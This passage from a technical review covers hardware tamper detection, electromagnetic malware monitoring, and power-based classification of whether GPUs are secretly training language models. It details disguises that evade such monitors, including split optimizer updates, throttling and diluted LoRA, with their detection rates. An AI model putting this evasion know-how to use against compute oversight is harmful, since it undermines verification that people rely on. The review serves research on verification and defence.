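A chip can also measure the power network from the inside while it runs. Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, did this on an FPGA with no extra hardware. One block of circuits does nothing except draw current, and the chip switches it on and off at a chosen frequency. A ring oscillator measures how far the supply voltage falls in response. If the oscillator completes n_off cycles with the load off and n_on with it on, the impedance is roughly

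|Z| ≈ (V/ΔI) × (n_off − n_on)/n_off

where V is the supply voltage and ΔI the extra current. For example, if an extra 0.5 amps on a 1-volt supply reduces the count from 200 to 199, the voltage has fallen by 5 millivolts and the impedance is 10 milliohms. The chip repeats this at 152 frequencies between 100 Hz and 588 MHz, which takes a few seconds.

Earlier designs used oscillators without a varying load. Mosavirik and colleagues argue that such passive sensors measure mostly resistance, but many alterations change capacitance or inductance.

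They measured several boards before and after altering them. The table gives the largest shift in average impedance at any frequency.

| Alteration | Largest shift (milliohms) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured again on another day | 1.67 | 316 MHz |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 | 1.57 kHz |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 | 39.9 MHz |
| Oscilloscope probe connected | 6.05 | 53 kHz |
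| Magnetic probe held close to the chip | 13.65 | 285 MHz |
| Part of the chip's package polished away | 18.49 | 431 MHz |
| 10-milliohm shunt resistor added | 52.08 | 588 MHz |

The magnetic probe is the most surprising entry because it did not touch the board. It was close enough to disturb the fields around the chip's wiring, so an eavesdropper who brings a probe this close could set off an alarm.

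The method would perform less well when inspecting new boards, because in these tests each board served as its own reference and process variation did not matter. The researchers used a different board of the same type for each alteration, ran all the tests at room temperature and chose their threshold after seeing the results. They describe the work as a first step. The method requires the chip to be running, so it complements Zhu and colleagues' test of unpowered boards. Each power network needs its own sensor, and only the manufacturer could build one into a finished accelerator.

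It is unclear whether either method could detect that someone had removed a chip and put it back. Mosavirik and colleagues expect the new solder to leave a detectable difference. Zhu and colleagues removed and replaced a chip on their PYNQ-Z1 boards, and the distance between the measurements before and after was at most 11.4, well below the threshold of about 100. That threshold has to allow for differences between boards, so an owner with a reference for each board could set a lower one and might notice the change.

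In a chip mounted face down, the back of the silicon faces the heat sink, and an attacker who removes the cooling parts can reach the circuits through it. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) used impedance sensing to detect such tampering on a 16-nanometre AMD chip at several temperatures. *ChipletQuake* applies the same principle to dies that share a power network inside one package.

Impedance might also help identify individual devices. Mosavirik and colleagues noticed small differences between genuine boards of the same type, which could reveal that someone had swapped a board for an identical model. They did not measure enough boards to know whether every board is distinguishable. Staat and colleagues cite a radio fingerprint developed by DeJean and Kirovski, who made hardware tags that an inspector could authenticate by measuring their response to radio waves at close range.

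### Timing reflections on a bus

Power measurements may miss a probe on a data line, but the line itself can reveal it. A fast electrical pulse travels along a line at about 15 centimetres per nanosecond on a typical board. Wherever the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, part of the pulse reflects:

reflected share = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

Time-domain reflectometry locates a probe by sending a pulse down a line and timing the reflection. If an attacker connects a 1,000-ohm probe to a 50-ohm line, the impedance at that point falls to 47.6 ohms, and about 2.4% of the pulse's voltage returns inverted. If the probe is 6 centimetres away, the reflection arrives after 0.8 nanoseconds. A measurement of total impedance would not show where the probe is.

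Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, in *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, proposed in 2020 to build it into computers. In outline, such a monitor works as follows:

1. While the machine is in a trusted state, a circuit at the end of each line records the reflections as a reference. Solder joints, connectors and small variations in the line all contribute to the pattern.
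2. During use, the circuit keeps recording reflections. Wei and Yang, in *Introducing DIVOT*, use the data signals already on the bus for this, so the monitor can work during normal transfers.
3. The circuit compares the new pattern with the reference. A large difference suggests that someone has attached a probe or replaced part of the line.

The patent text *Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture* describes checks in both directions between a processor and a memory module. Each end can then detect a change at the other, for example if someone moves the module to a different machine.

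In theory, this is the most promising of the three methods for finding an interposer. An extra 2 centimetres of line would delay the reflection from the memory module by about 0.27 nanoseconds, and the added connectors would reflect part of the signal too. However, if the interposer was already there when the owner recorded the reference, the reference would include its effects. The method also needs precise timing circuits in the processor or memory module, which a buyer cannot add later.

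Researchers disagree about whether bus monitoring is the right defence. Harrison and colleagues recommend starting with cryptography, because an attacker who probes a properly encrypted and authenticated line learns nothing, however well the probe is hidden. They would use tamper detection for the parts of a board that cannot encrypt, such as power regulators and simple analogue circuits, and as a second layer elsewhere. Wei and Yang object that encrypting a bus adds delay and uses power. The interposer attacks succeeded against encryption that was already in commercial use, which is a reason to use both encryption and monitoring.

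Reflection timing can also monitor a protective mesh. *Low-Cost Time-Domain Reflectometry System for Tamper-Sensing Mesh Monitoring* presents a circuit whose components cost about €10 and whose resolution is a few hundred picoseconds. At a resolution of 200 picoseconds, the circuit could locate a break in the mesh to within about 1.5 centimetres.

### Monitoring radio waves inside a metal case

Commercial key-storage modules mostly rely on switches and meshes to detect tampering. According to the product documents that Staat and colleagues cite, Amazon's module has a switch on its removable cover that triggers erasure of the keys. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card with a higher security rating, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. A lid switch does not detect a hole drilled elsewhere. A mesh covers the whole surface, but it is expensive to make, and nobody can open a mesh-covered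 module for repairs and reseal it.

A system can monitor a whole server case with radio waves instead of a mesh. A wave from one antenna reflects off the metal walls and components and reaches a second antenna along many paths. The copies reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. Moving a cable, inserting a needle or lifting the lid changes some of the paths, which changes the strength of the received signal. After a repair, the owner can record a new reference measurement for later comparison.

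To compare two recordings, Staat and colleagues calculate a normalised distance at each frequency:

d = 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²)

Here a is the amplitude of the received signal and b is its amplitude in the reference. The distance d is 0 if they are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. If the signal doubles, d is 0.2, whether the signal was strong or weak. An ordinary Euclidean distance would give almost no weight to the frequencies where little signal gets through, and these can contain clear evidence of tampering. The monitor averages d over all frequencies and compares the result with a threshold.

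The researchers began with an empty aluminium box and used a robot to lower needles through small holes in the lid. They could detect needles as thin as 0.1 mm at a depth of 16 mm. A 0.3 mm needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 mm inside, because the field is weak near a metal wall. This insensitive zone can extend a quarter of a wavelength from the wall, which is about 8 mm at 9 GHz and 37 mm at 2 GHz. Adding a mainboard or a radio-absorbing mat to the box made detection harder but still possible.

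### Ten days in a Dell server

The main test used a working Dell PowerEdge 2850, a server two rack units (9 centimetres) high. The researchers put two antennas inside and connected them to a network analyser outside, which measured at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz in a quarter of a second. They averaged ten of these measurements for each reading.

Components blocked most of the lid's 636 holes, leaving 170 that could take a needle. With the fans off, the researchers mapped how strongly a needle affected the signal at each position. One region was largely insensitive because components shaded it from the antennas. The researchers excluded that region from the remaining tests, along with two holes where the airflow might have moved the needle, which left 117 positions. They suggest adding antennas if the insensitive region needs protection. The underside of the mainboard is probably a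 blind spot too, since it is close to the bottom of the case.

For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep while the processors alternated between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours. Their temperature changed by more than 20 °C. The distance from the reference rose and fell with the load even without the needle. The needle was still distinguishable from normal operation at most positions, but not every one.

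To improve this, the researchers discarded the least stable 30% of the frequencies, leaving 350 of the 500. They measured stability before the test by taking 300 readings of the untampered server under random loads and noting the largest distance from the reference at each frequency. This step needs no examples of tampering, so an owner could do it for every server.

With the remaining frequencies, the monitor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, depending on the time. The study does not report how many positions the monitor missed with all 500 frequencies, so the size of the improvement is unclear, although the plots show less overlap between tampered and untampered readings.

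The detection rate of 97% to 99% applies only to the region that the antennas covered well. If the monitor missed the needle at all 53 other usable holes, its detection rate over the whole server would be 67% or 68%. The researchers also set the threshold just high enough that no untampered reading in the test exceeded it, which guaranteed a false-positive rate of zero. Another ten days of testing might have produced a few false alarms. At one reading every 2.5 seconds, a false-positive rate of one in a million would mean about one false alarm per server each month, which could be disruptive if the server responds by erasing its keys.

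Opening the case is much easier to detect. In a separate test, removing the server's lid changed the signal far more than the needle did. A simple switch also detects an open lid, so radio is mainly useful for detecting smaller intrusions.

A network analyser is too bulky and expensive to put in every server, so during the ten-day test the researchers also took readings through the same antennas with two ultra-wideband radio chips that cost less than $5 each. The chips detected the needle at 90 to 108 of the 117 positions (77% to 92%), again with no false positives on the test data.

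These results come from one server whose lid already had holes in it. An intruder would have to make an opening or use an existing one, and drilling might disturb the signal. The study did not test ageing or the temperatures, humidity and shocks of shipping, so it provides little evidence that a reference recorded at the factory would still be valid on delivery.

### A programmable reflecting surface

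A monitor that transmits across 7 GHz of spectrum may interfere with other radio services and break regulations. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues studied how to use less spectrum. They put two antennas in a desktop computer and lowered a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into the case at 250 positions.

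Measuring across the full 7 GHz detected every needle. Measuring only 20 MHz around 4.79 GHz missed 193 of the 250 (77.2%). The frequencies a needle affects depend on its position, so a narrow band often contains no sign of it.

The researchers had also installed a programmable reflecting surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors. Software can switch each reflector between two states, one of which inverts the reflected wave. The settings affect how the waves combine inside the case. Across 50 random settings, the share of missed needles at 4.79 GHz ranged from 36% to 70%.

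An owner cannot test every setting with needles, so the researchers had software search for the setting that made the received signal as weak as possible, because a small change in one path then alters the total by a larger proportion. If two paths contribute 1.00 and −0.99, the total is 0.01, and a change of 0.01 in either path can double it. If they contribute 1.00 and 0.99, the same change alters the total by only 0.5%. The optimised settings came out near the lower end of the range for random ones. This was an improvement, but the narrowband monitor probably still missed at least a third of the needles.

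The surface was more effective against interference from a fan. For this test, the software searched for the setting at which the signal fluctuated least with the fan running. The results are for a 20 MHz band around 5.31 GHz, and the results for random settings are averages.

| Surface setting | Fan during test | Fan when threshold was set | False-positive rate | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
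| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | On | Off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77.0% |
| Optimised | Off | Off | 0% | 24.8% |
| Optimised | On | Off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Optimised | On | On | 0% | 22.8% |

With random settings, the owner has to choose between constant false alarms and missing most of the needles. The optimised setting nearly removes the fan's effect, but the monitor still misses more than a fifth of the needles.

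The surface also makes it harder to deceive the monitor with an injected signal. An attacker with an exact copy of the computer could measure how a needle changes the received signal, then transmit a signal that cancels the change. If the surface switches between secret random settings, the needle's effect changes with each one, so the attacker no longer knows what to cancel. The attacker's best remaining option in the study was to cancel the average effect over many settings. The monitor then missed fewer than 10% of the needles at the frequencies where the surface had the most influence. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues calculated these results from recorded signals without transmitting a cancelling signal, but they assumed that the attacker could inject it perfectly, which would be difficult in practice.

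These two uses of the surface conflict, because suppressing the fan requires a carefully chosen setting, while resisting injected signals requires unpredictable ones. The researchers suggest preparing many optimised settings, making a reference recording for each, and switching among them at random, but they have not yet tested this.

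## Detecting malicious programs on processors

The tests in the previous section find nothing if an intruder changes only the software. Antivirus software on the machine might detect the change, but an intruder who controls the machine may be able to disable that software. A separate monitor that measures current or electromagnetic radiation from outside the machine would keep working.

This approach suits small devices that run one program for years, such as infusion pumps and industrial controllers. Most of the evidence comes from such devices.

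### How loops show up in the spectrum

Simple programs spend most of their time in loops. If each pass through a loop takes T seconds, the loop produces the peaks described earlier at a distance of 1/T from the clock frequency. At Georgia Tech, Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2016) used these peaks to determine which part of a program was running and how long each pass through a loop took, without modifying the program.

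Code added to a loop makes each pass longer, which moves the peaks closer to the clock frequency. *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same group, gives an example. A program controlling a soldering iron ran on a board with a 1.008 GHz clock and produced a peak 2.41 MHz from the clock frequency, which means each pass took about 418 clock cycles. When the researchers inserted malicious instructions, the peak moved by 94 kHz, so the new code must have added about 17 cycles to each pass.

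A recording of t seconds can separate frequencies about 1/t apart, so one millisecond of signal gives a resolution of about 1 kHz. In principle, this resolution would reveal a change of a fifth of a clock cycle per pass through a loop. In practice, the time per pass varies, which blurs the loop's spectral peak.

A monitor can also detect an attack that runs only legitimate loops, by checking whether they run in a permitted order. For example, a syringe pump in the 2019 study reads a command, checks that it is authentic and then moves the syringe. The researchers exploited a flaw in the pump's software to skip the authenticity check.

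### EDDIE, step by step

Nazari, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *EDDIE*, turned these observations into a malware detector:

1. **Record normal runs.** Software cuts the electromagnetic signal into short windows and computes the spectrum of each one.
2. **Match spectra to loops.** During training only, a few extra instructions in the program mark which loop is running. The researchers then select the peaks that identify each loop.
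3. **List the permitted transitions.** The program's source code shows which loops can follow which.
4. **Test new spectra.** While the device is in use, a statistical test compares the recent positions of each peak with those from training, for the current loop and any loop that may come next. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which the paper cites, is suitable for this. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the training peaks were below 2.42 MHz but only 20% of the new ones are, the gap is at least 0.7.
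5. **Report repeated rejections.** One odd spectrum may be due to radio noise, so the monitor raises an alarm only after several in a row match none of the permitted loops.

The method needs no examples of malware. Nazari and colleagues tested it on a real internet-connected device and in a processor simulator. It detected bursts of injected code lasting a few milliseconds with high accuracy, and it also detected a few instructions added to an existing loop. In a demonstration described in *Leveraging Electromagnetic Emanations for IoT Security* (2017), Sehatbakhsh, Callan and colleagues placed an antenna 50 to 100 cm from a small Linux board. They reported over 95% accuracy and a detection delay of less than 45 milliseconds for attacks that included ransomware and the Mirai botnet, which floods other computers with traffic.

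### Testing EDDIE under less favourable conditions

The 2019 study is more informative about false alarms because it looked for conditions in which EDDIE fails. It introduced an improved monitor, REMOTE, and tested it with one improvement switched off at a time, so that it worked like EDDIE in that respect.

| Condition | Working like EDDIE | With the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna 50 cm from the board with the weakest signal | 80% of attacks detected | All detected |
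| Antenna 1 m from the same board | 55% detected | All detected |
| Trained on one FPGA board, used on 30 | Nearly 100% false positives on 13 boards | No errors |
| One FPGA board monitored for 24 hours | Far fewer attacks detected in about half of the hours | No change |
| Linux interrupting the program | Many false positives | No errors |

The 13 boards had slightly different clock frequencies from the one used for training, which moved all of their peaks. REMOTE corrects for this by expressing each frequency f relative to the clock frequency:

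f_norm = (f − f_clock) / f_clock

It also compares the total signal strength away from the clock frequency, which helps when the peaks are faint. It has separate reference spectra for interrupts, during which the processor briefly does something else. The new monitor doesn't need the source code, because it groups similar spectra automatically and records which group follows which.

The researchers attribute the poor results over 24 hours to the room's thermostat, which changed the board's temperature and shifted its clock by less than one part per million. On a 50 MHz clock, that shift is under 50 Hz, far too small for a one-millisecond window to resolve. Drift in the radio receiver, which cost less than $30, probably contributed.

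REMOTE raises an alarm after five unmatched spectra in a row, which takes 1.25 milliseconds. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tested it on four processors with clocks from 16 MHz to 1 GHz and on a robotic arm, and claim a false-positive rate below 0.1% in most cases. Many of those figures come from only 25 clean runs, and seeing no false alarms in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. In a longer test with the syringe pump, REMOTE detected all 1,000 attacks but also flagged 3 of 1,000 clean runs. If each run lasted about 150 milliseconds, like the one the paper plots, that is about one false alarm per 50 seconds of operation. On the robotic arm, REMOTE detected altered firmware in just over 98% of 1,000 runs.

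These experiments included unseen malware and unseen devices of the same model, but no unseen legitimate programs, which the monitor would flag as malicious.

### Earlier and parallel work

Hospitals often cannot install antivirus software or updates on medical equipment, because any change may require a new round of validation. Before EDDIE, *WattsUpDoc* (Clark, Ransford and colleagues, 2013) proposed an add-on that instead detects malware by measuring the whole device's power consumption. According to Fierce Biotech's *New antivirus system could protect medical devices from infection*, the add-on detected abnormal activity 94% of the time on deliberately infected machines, including a compounder for mixing drugs and an industrial-control workstation. SC Magazine's *Hospitals testing AC monitoring platform to spot malware in medical devices* gives 94% as a minimum for known malware, which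 is easier to detect than new malware, and reports that two hospitals had agreed to a trial. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues put the false-positive rate at 2% and consider such rates a serious problem for a monitor that is always on.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later funded a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, which aimed to determine what an embedded device is doing from its unintended emissions. The monitor has no connection to the device, so it cannot be infected along with it. Two projects from those years had the same goal. Georgia Tech's CAMELIA, described in Route Fifty's *Turning the IoT side channel from liability to asset* (2016), learned a device's normal emissions and looked for changes. The more ambitious LASSES system, described in *Control Flow Graph Modifications for Improved RF-Based Processor Tracking Performance* (2018),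 tried to follow a program from one basic block (a run of instructions without branches) to the next. Some blocks produce similar emissions, so the researchers rewrote the program to make them more distinct, which had limited effect on its speed but requires control of the software.

Covert cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect, because a miner repeats the same kind of calculation for as long as it can. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a GPU gives off a distinct magnetic signal while mining, which they attribute to a core feature of mining itself. If so, the detector would not need a separate reference for every mining program. Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers compared the signal with that of harmless GPU work and found it on more than one type of GPU. In *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*,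 Cao, Xu and colleagues have since worked on detecting the same signal without labelled examples.

### Fewer recordings and noisier surroundings

Recording reference signals for every path through a program takes a lot of manual work, so Vedros, Makrakis and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable EM-based Anomaly Detection For Embedded Devices Through Synthetic Fingerprinting*, generated them from the program's machine code. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious recording gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, was above 90%, and using synthetic instead of real signals reduced accuracy by only 1.3%, even when the attack consisted of just four instructions.

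*Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis* (Miller, Makrakis and colleagues, 2022) reported an AUC above 93% for unknown attacks when the noise was ten times as powerful as the signal. That still allows many false alarms, since a random clean recording would look more suspicious than a random malicious one up to 7% of the time.

### Recognising attacks from a network card's radiation

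A monitor can also record signals from the network adapter, through which many attacks arrive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, fixed a magnetic probe next to a USB network adapter while it served a working blog. They recorded normal browsing and seven kinds of attack traffic, such as flooding, port scanning and attempts to inject database commands. Ordinary visitors kept using the site during the attacks. A small neural network then classified one-second recordings by how their spectrum changed over time.

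The probe's signal depends on the timing, rate and burstiness of the requests and does not reveal their contents, so one malicious request among many ordinary ones would probably go unnoticed.

The researchers report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false ones, averaged over the eight classes. Guessing would score about 12.5%.

| Test | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same adapter, new recording sessions | 80.7% |
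| Unseen attack tools | 85.0% |
| Unseen tool settings | 70.6% |
| Four unseen adapter models | 69.5% |
| The same four, after a little extra training on each | 79.4% |

The tests used different data, so the second row does not mean that unseen tools are easier to recognise. The study did not test kinds of attack that were absent from training, and the classifier has no category for them.

Many of the errors confuse one attack with another, which may not matter to someone who only wants an alarm. If these errors count as detections, the results on the original adapter correspond to a detection rate of roughly 96% and a false-positive rate of 7.5%. Because the classifier makes a decision every second, the false-positive rate would produce about 270 false alarms an hour during normal browsing. The score fell to 39% when the researchers added noise with a tenth of the signal's power. A data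 centre has much more electrical noise than a laboratory bench, and its network cards handle far more traffic than a USB adapter.

### Classifying work on mixed hardware

Many systems now combine general-purpose processors with specialised accelerators. In *HAWC-Leak*, Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the active accelerator from power draw. They loaded an FPGA with circuits for three cryptographic algorithms (AES, SHA-256 and elliptic-curve cryptography) and for a neural network, and measured the current through a shunt on the chip's core supply. Their classifier distinguished the four workloads and an idle state with 100% accuracy.

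The task was much easier than the title suggests. Only one accelerator ran at a time, and the cryptographic circuits processed ten fixed inputs each. A trigger signal from the chip marked the exact start of each calculation, and an outside monitor would not have that signal. Recordings were 130 samples long for AES and 24,500 for SHA-256, elliptic-curve cryptography and the idle state, so a classifier could recognise AES from the recording settings alone. Most workloads also had their own FPGA configuration, and differences in layout can make circuits look more distinct than they are, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Trojans. The experiment used one board and five known classes, so it provides no evidence about unseen devices or programs.

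### From small devices to servers

The syringe pump has one processor core and runs one legitimate program. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues ran ransomware alongside it, with the board switching between the two about every 10 milliseconds. The monitor detected the ransomware in all 25 runs. This worked because the monitor could treat everything except the one known program as suspicious. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues say that handling several legitimate programs would take significant further work.

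A server may run hundreds of legitimate programs at once, and nobody can record a reference for every combination. If each core of a 64-core processor runs one of only ten known loops, there are almost 100 billion combinations, even if it doesn't matter which core runs which loop. REMOTE starts with the ten strongest peaks in a spectrum, and a malicious program on one core of 64 might not produce any of them. In the 2020 thesis *Software profiling via electromagnetic side-channel signal*, Nazari proposes separating the emissions of different cores mathematically. Standard methods for this need at least as many sensors as sources, which is feasible for a few cores but hardly for 64.

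Interference from nearby devices is also a problem. REMOTE ignores it by listing the frequencies present when the monitored device is idle, but according to the paper, this works only if the nearby devices are not identical to the monitored one. This is a limitation in server racks, where the machines are usually identical.

Correcting for the clock frequency also works less well on a server. The correction is accurate only if a loop speeds up in proportion to the clock, but server programs often wait for memory, which doesn't speed up with the processor's clock. If each pass takes 100 clock cycles plus a 50-nanosecond wait, the peak is 10 MHz from the clock frequency at 2 GHz. When the processor speeds up to 3 GHz, the corrected distance is 15 MHz, but the true distance is 12 MHz. A monitor would need a separate reference for each clock speed, and memory delays also vary with what the other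 cores are doing.

The references go out of date whenever the software changes. An infusion pump may keep the same program for years, but a server can receive updates every week, and a cloud company does not know in advance what its customers will run. Vedros and colleagues generate references from machine code, which might help an owner who has all the programs. However, their method is for embedded devices, and to work on servers it would have to model caches, memory and many cores.

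Measuring total power, as WattsUpDoc does, avoids the need to follow individual loops, but the measurement includes every component on the shared power supply. If a 64-core processor draws 320 watts under load, one core accounts for about 5 watts, or 0.6% of the total in a server that draws 800 watts. A change in fan speed could easily hide a difference that small. On a busy server, malware may not increase the power at all, because it displaces other work on the cores. Many servers also split the load between two power supplies, so a meter on one cord misses part of it.

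Large, sustained changes, such as cryptocurrency mining on a server that is normally idle at night, should still be detectable. Detection is also more promising on GPUs than on general-purpose processors, because a single training or inference job often occupies the whole chip for a long time.

Servers also contain small computers that resemble the devices in these studies, such as the baseboard management controller, which runs firmware that rarely changes. An intruder who takes over this controller can control the whole machine. A magnetic probe fixed above the chip would be much closer to EDDIE's original setting than an antenna pointed at the server, though none of these studies tried this.

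## Checking what a GPU is running from its supply current

A GPU operator may have agreed to run only finished models. The verifier then wants to know whether a GPU is secretly training one, which is a narrower question than whether it is running any unexpected program.

### What training and inference do to the current

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training repeats three phases:

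1. **Forward pass.** The GPU runs some text through the model, which predicts each next token.
2. **Backward pass.** The GPU calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
3. **Optimizer update.** The GPU changes the weights.

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because inference needs only forward passes. A verifier who does not know how much text the GPU processed cannot use this difference directly. The average ratio of computation to memory traffic does not reliably identify training either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had a ratio within the range of training.

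The optimizer update is more distinctive because it makes the current drop briefly once per training step. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and each step uses 4,096 tokens. The forward and backward passes need about six operations per weight per token, or 200 trillion in total, which takes half a second at 400 trillion operations a second. The update needs only a dozen or so operations per weight, but the GPU has to read every weight and some associated values from memory, then write the new ones back. At 14 bytes per weight, that is 112 gigabytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds at the H200's top memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Most of the arithmetic circuits are idle during that time, so the GPU draws less current.

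Inference can also cause changes like this. When a chatbot receives a question, the GPU first processes all the question's tokens together (prefill), which is much like a forward pass in training. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode) and spends much of that time waiting for memory. A drop in current therefore doesn't prove that the GPU is training, and a verifier also has to consider the drop's depth, length and frequency content. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

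### Two ways to judge a recording

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two procedures. In the first, the verifier records labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work on their own GPUs, trains a classifier to distinguish them, and applies it to the operator's GPUs. The classifier may fail if the operator's models, software or chips differ from the verifier's. The operator can also change how the training runs. For example, if training normally uses 40% of a GPU's capacity and inference uses 20%, slowing training until it also uses 20% would hide that difference but double the training time, a delay that a government might accept.

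In the second procedure, which Kimpson calls a signature check, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code and record the GPUs while they run permitted work. A monitor later flags anything that differs from these recordings. This check needs no examples of prohibited work, and it is harder to evade, because hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just avoid looking like training.

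The main drawback is that inspectors need access to secret code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a while, with limited communication with their home country. They would have to look at the code again whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature. But they might not need to see sensitive questions, since a model should produce much the same signature when it answers questions about cybersecurity as when it answers questions about sports.

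*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests the verifier could instead run the declared work on their own similar hardware. The signatures would then have to carry over from one chip to another, and process variation makes that less certain. The verifier's hardware could also contain a backdoor.

The reference readings can also come from training alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector built from the power readings of a GPU training Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, resembled this reference, while readings from inference and from training an image-recognition network did not. The method might help confirm that a declared training run took place, but it is less suited to finding hidden training, which the operator would try to make look different.

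### Classifying 930 ordinary recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp took the classifier approach in their study of a single H200's supply current. They used 17 publicly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and recorded each one during inference and three forms of training:

- full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights of an existing model
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights
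- gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several batches of text before each update

They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle GPU. With ten recordings of each combination, this made 930 five-second traces.

The classifier reduces each trace to 30 numbers that don't depend on the signal's overall strength, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band. It then uses two random forests, each combining the votes of many decision trees. The first separates AI from non-AI work, and the second separates training from inference.

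The classifier was 97% accurate on models held out of its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with the sampling rate reduced by a factor of 256.

Identifying workloads would be harder in real use. Each trace contained one kind of work running continuously, whereas a GPU in real use switches between tasks and waits for requests. The inference recordings contained only prefill, although decode takes up much of a chatbot's running time. The researchers also made sure that every training trace included at least one complete optimizer update, but updates can be further apart when training the largest models. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each training step of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, so roughly one in five randomly timed five-second recordings would contain no update. A verifier who monitors continuously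 could use longer recordings.

### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 more traces of training disguised as inference, ten for each combination of model and disguise. The table gives detection rates for a classifier trained only on ordinary traces and for one also trained on examples of the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The researchers measured the loss of training speed on four models, relative to full fine-tuning.

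| Disguise | Detection rate, ordinary examples only | Detection rate, other disguises added | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the GPU | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference (diluted LoRA) | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

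Training takes 1.4 times as long with a 28% loss of speed and 3.3 times as long with a 69% loss. Diluted LoRA also limits what the operator can achieve, because LoRA can change a model less freely than full fine-tuning.

Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the update takes up only about 1% of the five-second recording, so it barely changes the classifier's 30 numbers, which summarize the whole recording. When the classifier was trained on examples of all four disguises but none from the model being tested, it detected diluted LoRA 86–100% of the time, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

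The added rule looks for the update directly. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip in the recording:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal strength) / (median signal strength)

If the median is 10 and the strength falls to 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of diluted LoRA. The rule changes the answer from "inference" to "training" if the depth exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 depending on the classifier. An idle or throttled GPU can also cause a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kHz. Idle periods fail this condition because they contain mostly high-frequency noise.

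The 98–100% rate is weaker evidence than the other rates in its column. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing how diluted LoRA evaded the classifier, so diluted LoRA was no longer an unknown disguise. They also set the threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms on the ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule did add false alarms.

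### The same task with a card's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari also used a random forest, but with the GPU's own sensors instead of an external probe. Their classifier uses nine readings that NVIDIA cards report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected 117 GPU-hours of readings from nine GPU models, a far more varied set of hardware than in either study with a current probe.

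The main reported accuracy is 98.2%, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. A new 30-second window began every 15 seconds, so a GPU doing only permitted work would produce about seven false flags an hour. The classifier that reached 98.2% was also trained on examples of every type of disguise.

The researchers tested the classifier against new disguises in five rounds. In each round, they devised disguises that exploited its current weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. When they left each family out of the training data in turn and tested on it, the detection rate averaged 92.2%, but was below 90% for five families. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for a form of diluted LoRA whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier.

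Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2%. They also compare the 42.6% with their own 48–88% for diluted LoRA and suggest that the probe's faster readings make evasion harder. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because Rahman and Tajdari tailored their disguise to the classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp apparently did not.

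The larger difference is who controls the measurement. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can falsify the readings. Ensuring this would require a tamper-resistant way to read them, signed transmission and protected monitoring software. Existing protections may not be enough. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly broken the secure environments built into processors, and that NVIDIA does not claim its version stops advanced physical attacks. A follow-up project described in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* would therefore add current probes, microphones and a thermal camera.

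### A signature check on one H200

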